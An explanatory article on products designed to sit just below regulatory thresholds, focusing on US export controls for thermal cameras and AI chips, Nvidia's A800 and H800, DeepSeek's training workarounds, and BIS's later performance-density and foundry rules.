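# Products Designed to Fall Just Below Regulatory Performance Thresholds

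## What a performance threshold is and why products gather just below it

A performance threshold is the value at which a rule begins to apply to a product. The United States requires a licence to export a thermal camera with a high frame rate to most countries, but usually not one with a low frame rate. It also taxes new cars whose fuel economy falls below a set figure. Aviation authorities in many countries place more requirements on the owners of drones that weigh 250 grams or more. The property that the regulator measures, such as frame rate, fuel economy or weight, is the control parameter. A threshold is a bright line if it determines whether the rule applies without an official judging the individual case.

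Manufacturers can read these rules, and some make sub-threshold products, which they deliberately design or alter so that the control parameter falls just below a threshold. The practice has drawn most attention since 2022, when the US government restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China and the chip designer Nvidia responded with versions that stayed below the limit. But American courts were already ruling on goods made to qualify for a lower customs rate more than a century ago.

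### From a list entry to a licence

Export controls show most clearly how performance thresholds work. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the controls on commercial goods. Every entry on its Commerce Control List has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to BIS's *Classify your item*, the code consists of a digit for the broad category, a letter for the product group, and three digits for the specific entry. Each code has a description with technical parameters, and the exporter must check whether the item "fits the parameters", as BIS's *What is an ECCN?* puts it.

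Exporters usually classify their products themselves. A firm can ask the manufacturer for the code, work it out from the specifications, or request a ruling from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Only a ruling involves a government engineer before the goods leave. If no entry describes the item, it falls into a residual class called EAR99, which in most situations needs no licence. If an entry does describe it, the remaining steps, according to a BIS guide for exporters, are to find out why BIS controls the product, which destinations need a licence for that reason, and whether an exception applies.

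Slides from the US Department of Energy, for example, list thermal cameras that record more than 9 frames per second under ECCN 6A003 and those that record 9 or fewer under 6A993. Exporters could send 6A993 cameras without a licence to all but a handful of countries that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism.

The threshold determines only whether a seller must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, which is permission for a particular export. A separate licensing policy governs how BIS handles the application. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision of the chip rules, set out three such policies. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to grant the licence. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it by default, and under case-by-case review, they consider the application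 without a presumption either way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined what these policies meant in 2023 for the H100, an advanced Nvidia chip. An application to ship it to China would probably be denied, while an application to ship it to a French company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably be approved. An application to ship it to the German subsidiary of Tencent, a Chinese firm, would be reviewed case by case.

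BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one firm without changing the published list. Its regulations often apply when an exporter "knows or is informed" of some fact, so a notice informing the exporter is called an is-informed letter. Under the eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras*, for example, BIS may tell an individual exporter that sales to specified users now need a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. It may do so orally if a signed notice follows within two working days. BIS does not have to publish these letters. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Kendler (2022), then assistant secretary for export administration, would not comment on whether BIS had sent any to Nvidia and AMD, although both companies had already announced new licence requirements on their chips. In April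 2025 the government again notified Nvidia directly, this time about its H20 chip, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

### Why regulators measure a proxy

BIS is concerned about what an army could do with the camera, and it uses frame rate as a proxy, a property that is easy to measure and stands in for that hazard.

The reasons for working this way appear in the selection criteria of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common export control lists for weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military applications). The lists change regularly, most recently at a 2025 plenary according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, while the criteria date from 1994 and were amended a decade later. Under the criteria, as the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) reprints them, a dual-use item belongs on the list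 if it poses a hazard, meaning that it is a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. The states also weigh practical matters: whether buyers can get the item elsewhere, whether governments can effectively control its export, whether another regime already covers it, and whether they can write "a clear and objective specification of the item".

The last of these pushes the drafters towards numbers. An exporter in Oregon and a customs officer in Rotterdam have to reach the same answer about the same box, and they have to reach it before the sale, when the buyer has not yet done anything with the goods. Military significance does not appear on a data sheet, whereas frame rate does. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, counts the possibility of defining the controlled items among three assumptions on which cooperation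 over export controls rests. (The others are that governments can know against whom to direct the controls, and that they can control transfers at all.)

The 2022 chip rule shows that a threshold can measure something far removed from the hazard behind it. Kendler gave the government's reasons for the rule as military decision-making, planning and logistics, along with electronic warfare, surveillance and disinformation. When asked what parameters of artificial intelligence BIS had considered, she replied that the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters and not tied to a definition of AI. The parameters were a processing speed of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, together with a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for sending data to other chips. A seller can check both figures in an afternoon, but the list entry does not show whether a chip just below them is much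 less useful to a military planner.

Frame rate is only a proxy for the hazard, so a threshold based on it can catch harmless cameras and miss dangerous ones. A fire brigade's 30-frame camera exceeds the threshold but threatens no one. A 9-frame camera gives a choppier picture but still shows a warm body in the dark. BIS plainly recognises this. In the version of August 2026, the camera regulation requires a licence even at 9 frames per second or fewer if the exporter knows that a military user will get the camera, except in a listed group of countries. A similar requirement covers cameras that will be built into military equipment, with exceptions only for Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Regulators therefore use frame rate to classify most of the trade and rely on the buyer's identity in cases where they do not trust the frame rate.

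### The arithmetic of a line

Suppose a firm makes a handheld scanner that takes 124 scans per second. It sells 1,000 a year to one foreign country and earns $3,000 on each, or $3 million a year. The government now requires a licence for any scanner that takes 100 scans per second or more, with a presumption of denial, and the firm puts its chance of getting one at 5 per cent. Redesigning the scanner would cost $400,000. Customers would still buy 1,000 of the slower model a year, but they would pay $40 less per scanner for each scan per second the firm gives up.

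| What the firm does | Scans per second | Expected profit in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the scanner and applies for a licence | 124 | $150,000 |
| Redesigns to just below the threshold | 99 | $1,600,000 |
| Redesigns to well below the threshold | 79 | $800,000 |

The firm saves more than half of the profit by reducing the speed by a fifth. Reducing it by another 20 scans per second would cost the firm $800,000 and bring no further legal benefit, so it stops at 99 scans per second.

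Other firms make the same calculation. If their costs and margins are the same, they gain by slowing any scanner that runs at between 100 and about 160 scans per second to 99, but the maker of a 200-scan machine does better to keep its speed and accept the uncertainty of applying for a licence. As a result, many scanners run at 99 scans per second and few run at speeds in the range just above that, a pattern called bunching.

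Products gather just below the threshold because the rule changes abruptly there. If the government had instead charged a fee of $30 for each scan per second from 100 upwards, the firm would pay $750 a unit, keep $2.25 million, and have no reason to redesign the scanner. The licensing policy matters as much as the threshold number. If the policy presumed approval and the firm had a 90 per cent chance of getting a licence, applying would be worth $2.7 million, and the original scanner would stay on sale. In this example, the redesign is worthwhile only if the firm rates its chance of getting a licence below about 53 per cent. Firms therefore have most reason to design around a threshold when a licence application would almost certainly be refused.

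Economists call this kind of jump a notch. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers facing notches in the US Gas Guzzler Tax and mandatory fuel economy labels adjusted their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for the better treatment.

### Three routes below the threshold

The quickest route is to cut down an existing product. FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, says openly in *As far as 30 fps vs. 9 fps video rates are concerned* that it offers "fast video" and "slow video" options because customers can export the slow ones without a licence. According to the Department of Energy slides, many manufacturers sell both versions of a given model. Nvidia's A800 was also a cut-down chip, with slower links to other chips. A cut-down product may still have some of the capability that was restricted. If software sets the limit, other software may lift it, and in a 2009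 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a licence requirement on software that raises the frame rate of certain cameras.

A firm can also start from the threshold and design a new product to fit, as the makers of 249-gram drones did. This takes longer and costs more, but the engineers can focus the whole design on properties the rule does not measure, and the product may have no hidden capability for anyone to unlock or an inspector to find.

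The remaining method is to state a lower figure than the product can reach. The scanner firm could leave its machine unchanged and print "99" on the data sheet. This is sometimes a lie and sometimes honest, since the same engine can carry several power ratings depending on how its maker has set it up, and a rule may concern the rating. Either way, it works because companies along the supply chain rely on the stated figure instead of measuring performance themselves. CSET observed in 2023 that the foundries that manufacture chips for other firms lacked the technology to screen incoming design files for the controlled performance measures, so they relied mainly on their customers to supply accurate numbers.

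### Lawful design and evasion

Designing a product to fall just below a threshold is generally legal. The classic American statement of this principle is *United States v. Citroen* (1912), a U.S. Supreme Court case about import duty on pearls. In 1906 Bernard Citroen imported 37 pearls, drilled but loose. The duty was 60 per cent on pearls "set or strung" and 10 per cent on unstrung pearls. The government sought the higher rate because the seller had sometimes strung these pearls to display them and the buyer had worn them as a necklace before they crossed the Atlantic. The Court ruled against the government, holding that officials must classify an article in the condition in which it arrives, and that preparing it "for the express purpose of being imported at a lower rate" does not subject it to a higher one, provided the importer does not resort to "disguise or artifice".

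Ford's delivery vans illustrate the condition. According to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*, the government alleged that Ford shipped cargo vans from Turkey with sham rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles to pay 2.5 per cent duty instead of 25, and had the seats stripped out as soon as the vans cleared customs. Ford settled and no court found it liable, so these remain allegations. Ford and Citroen both stood to gain from a lower rate, so motive does not distinguish the cases. The difference is that Citroen's pearls really were loose when the officers examined them, whereas Ford's seats, on the government's account, were there to make a cargo van look like a passenger vehicle.

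Both are customs cases, and exports have separate rules. Shipping a controlled product without the required licence is a violation, which covers ordinary smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* also forbids false or misleading statements made in connection with an export, and any action taken "with intent to evade" the regulations. Wilful offenders face fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau can also bar a firm from exporting. A prosecutor might try to apply the evasion clause to a product designed to fall just below a threshold, but that would be an odd reading, since a firm whose product truly falls outside a requirement has no requirement to evade. CSET describes the chips that Nvidia designed to fall below the 2022 thresholds as "legally developed". A firm that prints "99" on a 124-scan machine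 to get it past the control is in a very different legal position, because the machine is controlled and the label is false.

A machine that actually runs at 99 scans per second is legal, but it may not be any safer. If the dangerous use needs at least 100 scans per second, the redesign has removed the danger and the rule has worked. If the danger grows steadily with speed, most of it remains, and if it depends mainly on the sharpness of the image, the lower speed has removed almost none of it. Anyone who sets or defends a threshold therefore needs to know when a product below it still poses the hazard.

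## Choosing what to measure: the 2022 chip rule and Nvidia's A800 and H800

BIS's 2022 chip rule used two measures, a chip's processing speed and its interconnect bandwidth, which is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Developers train a large AI model by splitting the computation across many chips, often thousands, that constantly pass results to each other. Hetzner (2023) writes in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* that the White House singled out chips with fast interconnects for this reason.

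### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published the thresholds in a new list entry, ECCN 3A090. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and all its inputs and outputs, but leaving out its connection to working memory.
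- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Many chips do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score at either length. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest score.

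Exporters take both figures from the manufacturer's documents. The technical notes to the entry define each rate as "the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure". The entry also covers chips that "are programmable to have" the 600 GB/s rate, so a firm could not avoid the controls by slowing the links in software.

BIS reviewed most licence applications for China under a presumption of denial. A chip that missed either condition fell under entry 3A991.p instead. That entry covers any chip with at least 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s, but it requires a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran, Syria and North Korea.

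The thresholds were based on a product already on sale. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China. According to the company's regulatory filing, reprinted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a performance score of 4,992, and its chip-to-chip speed at 600 GB/s. BIS set the speed threshold exactly at the A100's level and the performance threshold 4 per cent below it.

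### Two conditions, and only one to escape

BIS required both conditions so that the rule would not catch products that met only one. A gaming card can score above 4,800 but have no fast links to other cards, while a switch chip in a data centre moves large amounts of data but does little arithmetic. Kendler said that BIS had scoped its measures narrowly, to have "the least possible impact on commercial activity".

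But requiring both conditions also makes redesign cheap. Suppose that cutting a chip's processing to just under the threshold would lower its price by $9,000, and that cutting its links would lower it by $1,000. If the rule applies only when a chip meets both conditions, the maker can avoid it by cutting the links alone, losing $1,000. If the rule applies when a chip meets either condition, the maker has to cut both and loses about $10,000. In general, the maker loses the smaller of the two amounts under a "both" test and roughly their sum under an "either" test.

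BIS therefore could not have fixed the problem by lowering the processing threshold, the harder condition to avoid. If it had halved that threshold to 2,400, Nvidia could still have sold any chip with slow enough links.

The faster version of the H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. To bring the score below the threshold, Nvidia would have had to remove some 70 per cent of the chip's processing power, making the new chip slower than the A100 of 2020. Slowing the links between chips allowed Nvidia to comply without reducing its processing power.

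The A100 is more puzzling, because Nvidia could have brought it under the processing threshold by slowing its processing by about 4 per cent, but instead cut the speed of its links by a third. Timing may explain the choice. Nvidia probably began the redesign after the August notice, and if that notice was no more exact than Nvidia's description of it, the company could not have been sure that a 4 per cent cut would be enough.

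### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia confirmed on 7 November 2022 that it was offering a new chip in China, the A800. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found the chip on the websites of Chinese server makers, one of which had earlier advertised the same product with the A100. A company spokesperson said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, so no later than the end of October. The spokesperson also said that it met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second phrase addresses the rule's wording on programmable chips. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department.

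The H800, a version of the H100, followed on 21 March 2023, according to *H800 SXM5*, a page in Technical City's database of chip specifications. Sources disagree about how much slower its links are than the H100's, partly because Nvidia sold the H100 as both an SXM module for dense servers and a card for standard PCIe slots.

| Original chip | Version for China | Link speed, original | Link speed, China version | Reduction |
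|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | A800 | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| H100, SXM module | H800, SXM module | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 56% |
| H100, PCIe card | H800, PCIe card | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 33% |

The A800 figures come from a Chinese distributor's specifications, which Lee compared with those of the A100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that uses the chips, gives the figures for the SXM module. The figures for the card come from a data sheet from the distributor Integral System (2023).

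These speeds are for NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between its chips. The rule counted every input and output, so Nvidia could not have set NVLink to 599 GB/s. The H800 also has a PCIe connection to its host computer, which carries about 128 GB/s in both directions combined and brought the chip's total to about 528 GB/s.

The H800 kept the H100's processing speed. Zhao and colleagues measured 432 trillion operations per second during training, or 43.73 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak, which implies a peak of about 988 trillion and a score of about 15,800. That score is more than three times the processing threshold, but the entry did not cover the H800 because the chip fell below the other threshold.

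The H800 also lost speed at 64 bits. According to Integral System, the H800 card does only 0.8 trillion operations per second at that precision, against 51 trillion for the H100 card. Zhao and colleagues attribute this cut to regulatory compliance as well, although 3A090 did not require it. The likely cause is another part of the October rule, which restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers. As Kendler described it, that control began at 100 petaflops, or 100,000 trillion operations per second, at 64 bits within a specified volume. Reaching that figure would take about 2,000 H100 cards or 125,000 H800 cards. Developers train AI models mostly at 16 bits or fewer, so they lose little by the change. Weapons designers who simulate nuclear explosions, another concern behind the rule, generally need 64 bits. The redesign therefore made the chip much less useful for nuclear weapons work but left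 most of the hazard from AI.

The available sales figures show that the redesign preserved a large business, but not exactly how large. Nvidia had warned that the restrictions put about $400 million of sales to China at risk in a single quarter. It then told investors that the restrictions had reduced its revenue for the quarter to October 2022, but that this was "largely offset by sales of alternative products into China", according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A year later, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars*, an article in an industry newsletter, that Nvidia had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of A800s and H800s to China, but they gave no split between the models. Fortune (2023) reported that China and the other affected destinations had brought in about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but that share includes other products and countries, so it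 does not confirm the number of chips.

The rule gave Chinese chip designers the same incentive. BIS extended it to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and Kendler said this included Chinese designs that met the two conditions. A Chinese firm that relied on a foreign foundry could therefore slow the links on its chips or risk losing its manufacturer. Press reports named Biren, a designer in Shanghai, among the firms that slowed their processors for this reason. The incentive makes those reports plausible but does not prove them, and the evidence is weaker than for Nvidia, which confirmed its new chip.

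### Why slow links hurt, and when they do not

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a part of it. At every step of training, a chip does its share of the arithmetic, sends its results to other chips, and needs theirs before it can continue.

Suppose that in one step the chips spend 10 seconds on arithmetic and 5 seconds exchanging data. If they do one and then the other, the step takes 15 seconds. At half the link speed, the exchange takes 10 seconds and the step takes 20, although the chips calculate as fast as before. But if the developer can keep the chips calculating while the data travels, the step takes about 10 seconds at either link speed. The slower link then adds time only if the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

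This may be why observers judged the new chips so differently. Wayne Lam, an analyst whom Lee interviewed, called the A800 a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together. Patel and colleagues thought that a chip with slightly slower links would perform almost identically in real AI work. The effect of slower links depends on how much of the data exchange between chips a developer can overlap with computation. DeepSeek has published a detailed account of its efforts to do this.

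### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) states that the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran without a break. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding all earlier research and trial runs.

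The H800s were installed in servers of eight. Chips in the same server communicated over NVLink, the connection that Nvidia had slowed, while chips in different servers used InfiniBand, a network that runs through separate cards. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the limits of both.

The engineers gave up tensor parallelism, a common technique in which several chips share each individual multiplication and constantly exchange partial results. Zhao and colleagues explain that the reduced NVLink speed made it inefficient for training. Without it, the engineers had to reduce the memory used in training, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

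DeepSeek also designed the model to suit the network. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its specialised parts, called experts. It has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but uses only 37 billion for each token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Most layers have 256 experts spread over eight servers, and each token goes to eight experts. If those eight were all on different servers, the token would have to cross the slow network eight times, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once to each of those servers, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips.

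Even so, communication took about as long as arithmetic, so chips that did one after the other would have spent only about half their time calculating. DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds batches of data into the chain of chips from both ends and runs the communication for one batch during the arithmetic for another. According to the technical report, almost all of the communication between experts therefore added no time. DualPipe also required two copies of the model's parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that later work removed the need to feed data from both ends.

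DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks, about 15 per cent, for the remaining communication and wrote low-level instructions to keep that work from interfering with the other blocks. It also sent data to the experts at 8 bits instead of 16, which halved that part of the traffic.

### What the limit cost, and what it failed to prevent

Some of this effort had little to do with the export rule. The technical report attributes the heavy communication to traffic between servers, and Nvidia's H100 servers use network cards of the same speed. A developer with H100s would have faced much of the same problem and might well have written something like DualPipe. The effects clearly due to the rule were inside the server, where DeepSeek lost the option of tensor parallelism and had less NVLink capacity for passing tokens on. DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, which would show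 how much time these limits added. Even if the slower links were the reason for all 20 reserved blocks, the loss would be about 15 per cent of the chip.

Link speed also matters after training, when the model answers users. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a model like V3 could produce at most about 67 tokens per second over their InfiniBand network, but about 1,200 over the much faster links of a later Nvidia system. These figures are theoretical ceilings and don't compare an H800 with an H100, but they suggest that BIS was right to treat interconnect bandwidth as valuable.

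DeepSeek also had too few chips to fill its network, which was designed to hold 16,384. It installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", which Zhao and colleagues do not specify. The 600 GB/s threshold did not limit quantity, since a firm could buy as many chips below it as Nvidia would sell.

Despite these costs, the base version of V3 outscored Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in DeepSeek's own tests, by 87.1 to 84.4 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and by 61.6 to 49.0 on a set of mathematics problems. DeepSeek judged the chat version comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time, though it trailed both on factual questions in English. V3 needed about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as the Llama model, so much of its efficiency came from its design and would have helped on any chip.

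The limit therefore did require extra engineering work, but most of it had to be done only once. DeepSeek has released its communication software publicly, so other developers with H800s can build on it. A cut in processing speed is harder to make up with software, because better scheduling can reduce a chip's idle time but cannot raise its peak speed. Kendler had described the aim as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China, and by that standard the threshold was too permissive because it left the H800's processing speed intact.

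BIS came to a similar view well before V3 appeared. According to Export Compliance Daily, it justified its next rule partly by saying that chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training. That rule dropped the interconnect test (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

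## Changing the measure: total processing performance and performance density

BIS issued its revised chip rule on 17 October 2023. The rule dropped the interconnect test, so slow links no longer exempted a chip. BIS (2023) kept 4,800 as a threshold for processing performance alone, which covered the A800 and the H800. It also added a performance density threshold so that buyers could not replace one large controlled chip with several small uncontrolled ones.

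The official text is unclear about whether the interconnect test remains. BIS told a commenter that it was retaining the transfer-rate parameter, but none of the new tests includes it, and CSET lists it as removed.

### The two formulas

Total processing performance (TPP) is the 2022 performance score with a new name and clearer instructions:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

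As in 2022, the exporter takes the highest result for any bit length the chip can use.

BIS rewrote the definition after commenters complained that the industry had no consistent meaning for "operations". Manufacturers can count operations in ways that make a chip look faster. For example, many AI chips can skip zeros, and their makers often advertise twice the normal speed for data that contains enough of them. CSET explains that TPP uses the speed on dense matrices, which are tables of numbers in which the chip skips nothing.

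Performance density (PD) relates that score to the size of the chip:

PD = TPP ÷ applicable area of the chip, in square millimetres

A chip may contain several dies, the pieces of silicon that carry its circuits. To calculate the area, an exporter adds up the whole area of every logic die with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. Manufacturers typically use these transistors on processes of 16 nanometres and below. The total includes caches, the small memories built into a logic die, but not separate memory stacks in the same package. It also excludes dies with the older flat transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap, older silicon.

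Density is a proxy for how advanced a chip is. A chip that fits more operations into each square millimetre usually needs less energy per operation, which makes it cheaper to train a large model on many such chips. BIS could instead have lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600 without adding a density test. CSET thinks officials wanted roughly that, but that the lower threshold alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards, which the government did not mean to control.

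### The four tests

The revised entry, 3A090, has two tiers, each with two alternative tests. A data-centre chip belongs to a tier if it meets either test.

| Test | TPP | PD | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | full licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | full licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | advance notification |
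| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | advance notification |

Dividing the A100's TPP of 4,992 by its die area of 826 square millimetres gives a PD of about 6.04. The chip meets the first test because its TPP is above 4,800, and the second because its PD is above 5.92. BIS seems to have used the A100 as its reference point again, since the density threshold is 2 per cent below the chip's PD.

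If Nvidia had slowed the A100's processing by 4 per cent, enough to escape the 2022 rule, the chip's TPP would have fallen to 4,799 and its PD to 5.81, putting it in the middle tier. Nvidia would still have had to notify BIS before selling it to China, and BIS could have objected.

### What a larger die does

Because PD is TPP divided by area, a designer can lower it by making the chip larger, without reducing its speed. For example, a data-centre chip might have a TPP of 2,300, a little under half the A100's.

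| Die area (mm²) | PD | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 6.05 | full licence (a.2) |
| 600 | 3.83 | notification (b.2) |
| 750 | 3.07 | no control under 3A090 |

All three versions do the same arithmetic at the same speed. The larger ones cost more to make because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. But caches count toward the area, so a designer could fill the extra space with memory that makes the chip more useful.

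This works only up to a point, because a lithography machine can print a single die of at most about 860 square millimetres. Once TPP reaches 2,400, a chip stays out of the middle tier only if its PD is below 1.6. That takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of logic, so a maker would have to join two very large dies in one package. At a TPP just below 2,400, 750 square millimetres is enough. Anyone who wants to sell the fastest possible single-die chip to Chinese data centres without asking BIS will therefore aim for a TPP slightly under 2,400 and a large die.

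The PD thresholds also cover some chips because they are efficient. A 270-square-millimetre data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 has a PD of 5.93, which puts it in the same tier as the H100, even though the H100 has nearly ten times its processing performance. A buyer may want the smaller chip only to run trained models on little electricity. The problem grows as manufacturing improves, because moving an unchanged design to a finer process shrinks the die and raises its PD, so a chip can become controlled without getting any faster.

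### Splitting a chip into pieces

BIS said it added performance density because a Chinese buyer could otherwise purchase "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together matched a restricted one.

If the A100 were cut into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, so a test of TPP alone would not restrict any of them. But each would also have a third of the area, about 275 square millimetres, so its PD would stay at 6.04 and it would need a full licence under a.2.

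Splitting the chip four ways would give each piece a TPP of 1,248, which is below the 1,600 floor in every test, so density would no longer matter. A second safeguard requires exporters to calculate TPP and PD at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, because US export rules define an integrated circuit broadly enough to cover several packages on a common board. Four quarter-size chips on one board therefore count as one item with a TPP of 4,992. CSET notes that BIS had treated boards this way since 2022.

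Neither safeguard covers four such chips on four separate boards. A buyer can import those freely and wire them together, but each board needs its own memory, power and network connection, and the links between boards slow the system down. Matching the processing performance of one H100 would take 13 of these chips. BIS in effect judged that, for chips with a total processing performance below 1,600, this difficulty and expense would protect the control well enough.

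In the rule, BIS also returned to links between chips by asking industry for designs that would let a limited group of chips, perhaps 256, work together at full speed while restricting communication with anything outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second. BIS suggested enforcing the limit with tamper-proof cryptographic keys in each device, and said it could then exempt such products from the entry. This limit on link speed would be far lower than the earlier one and fixed in hardware, so that a powerful chip could be used safely for small jobs.

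### Gaming chips and the notification route

A modern gaming card does much the same arithmetic as an AI chip, so the two cannot be distinguished by TPP and PD. BIS therefore excluded chips from the entry if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres and their TPP is below 4,800. According to BIS, the exemption was meant to stop the new thresholds from covering more and more of these chips as technology improves.

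This part of the rule no longer provides a clear-cut test. According to CSET, officials and lawyers look for features that only a data centre would use, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and read the press releases and data sheets. Two chips with identical performance figures can be classified differently because the brochure for one mentions servers. BIS asked the public for a more specific definition.

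Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more remain under control, whatever their purpose, but they qualify for the same lighter treatment as data-centre chips in the middle tier. This is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For a sale to China, it works as follows:

1. The seller obtains a written purchase order and notifies BIS before the first shipment under it.
2. BIS and the other export control agencies have 25 calendar days to review the notification.
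3. On the twenty-fifth day, BIS's online system issues a confirmation number or tells the seller that the exception is unavailable.

The exception never covers military users. Sellers need to notify BIS only for sales to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The 2023 rule extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, but sellers can use the exception for most of these without notifying BIS. CSET gives the example of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which sellers must notify BIS about when selling to China but not when selling to a Vietnamese subsidiary of the Chinese firm Baidu.

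If the target is military AI, the RTX 4090 is the clearest case of a product that the new measure covers by mistake, because most people who buy one want to play games. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year and only 200 additional licence applications, so it knew that most of the new paperwork would concern chips it was less worried about. The notifications did let officials see who was buying those chips. CSET calls the notification procedure an expedited licence and notes that BIS did not publish its standard for deciding.

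### A threshold that a foundry can check

Foundries cannot read TPP or PD from a customer's design file. The finished chip may also score lower than the die, because manufacturers often disable part of a die during testing and packaging. BIS therefore needed an additional threshold for foundries, based on something they could observe. In 2023 it asked for criteria that a foundry already knows or can easily determine, and that strongly indicate that a chip is controlled.

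Under the 2023 rule, an order from a Chinese firm for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor) is a "red flag". The foundry must then investigate before it ships the product, and can clear the flag by establishing that the product is outside the controls. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, so an order for it would raise the flag.

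The red flag had the same weakness as the 2022 rule, since a designer could avoid it by avoiding just one of its two conditions, either by stopping at 49 billion transistors or by leaving out the high-bandwidth memory. BIS still prohibited making a controlled chip for China without a licence, but the foundry would have had less reason to check whether a chip was controlled.

BIS reversed the burden in January 2025. It presented BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) as a response to requests from the public for more guidance on checking customers. Under this rule, foundries and packaging firms must presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a data-centre chip in the top tier, 3A090.a, and needs a licence. They could overcome the presumption in three ways:

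- The chip's designer had approved or authorised status. Firms that want a place on BIS's approved lists must apply to a government committee, according to BIS (2026).
- The foundry packaged the chip itself and confirmed that it had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.
- A packaging firm on BIS's approved list confirmed the same thing.

A foundry can estimate the transistor count from the area of the die and the density of its own manufacturing process, without relying on the customer's description. Smaller designers without approved status mostly used the transistor-count routes, according to the Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The report describes how a Chinese firm might exploit these routes by setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI chip into parts with fewer transistors than the limit, and having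 a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed those routes to overcoming the presumption for designers in places where the most advanced AI chips already need a licence. The change applies if either the designer is located in such a place or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. These places include China and Russia, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely points of diversion. An affected designer now needs approved or authorised status, or its manufacturer needs a licence, even if the chip has a low transistor count.

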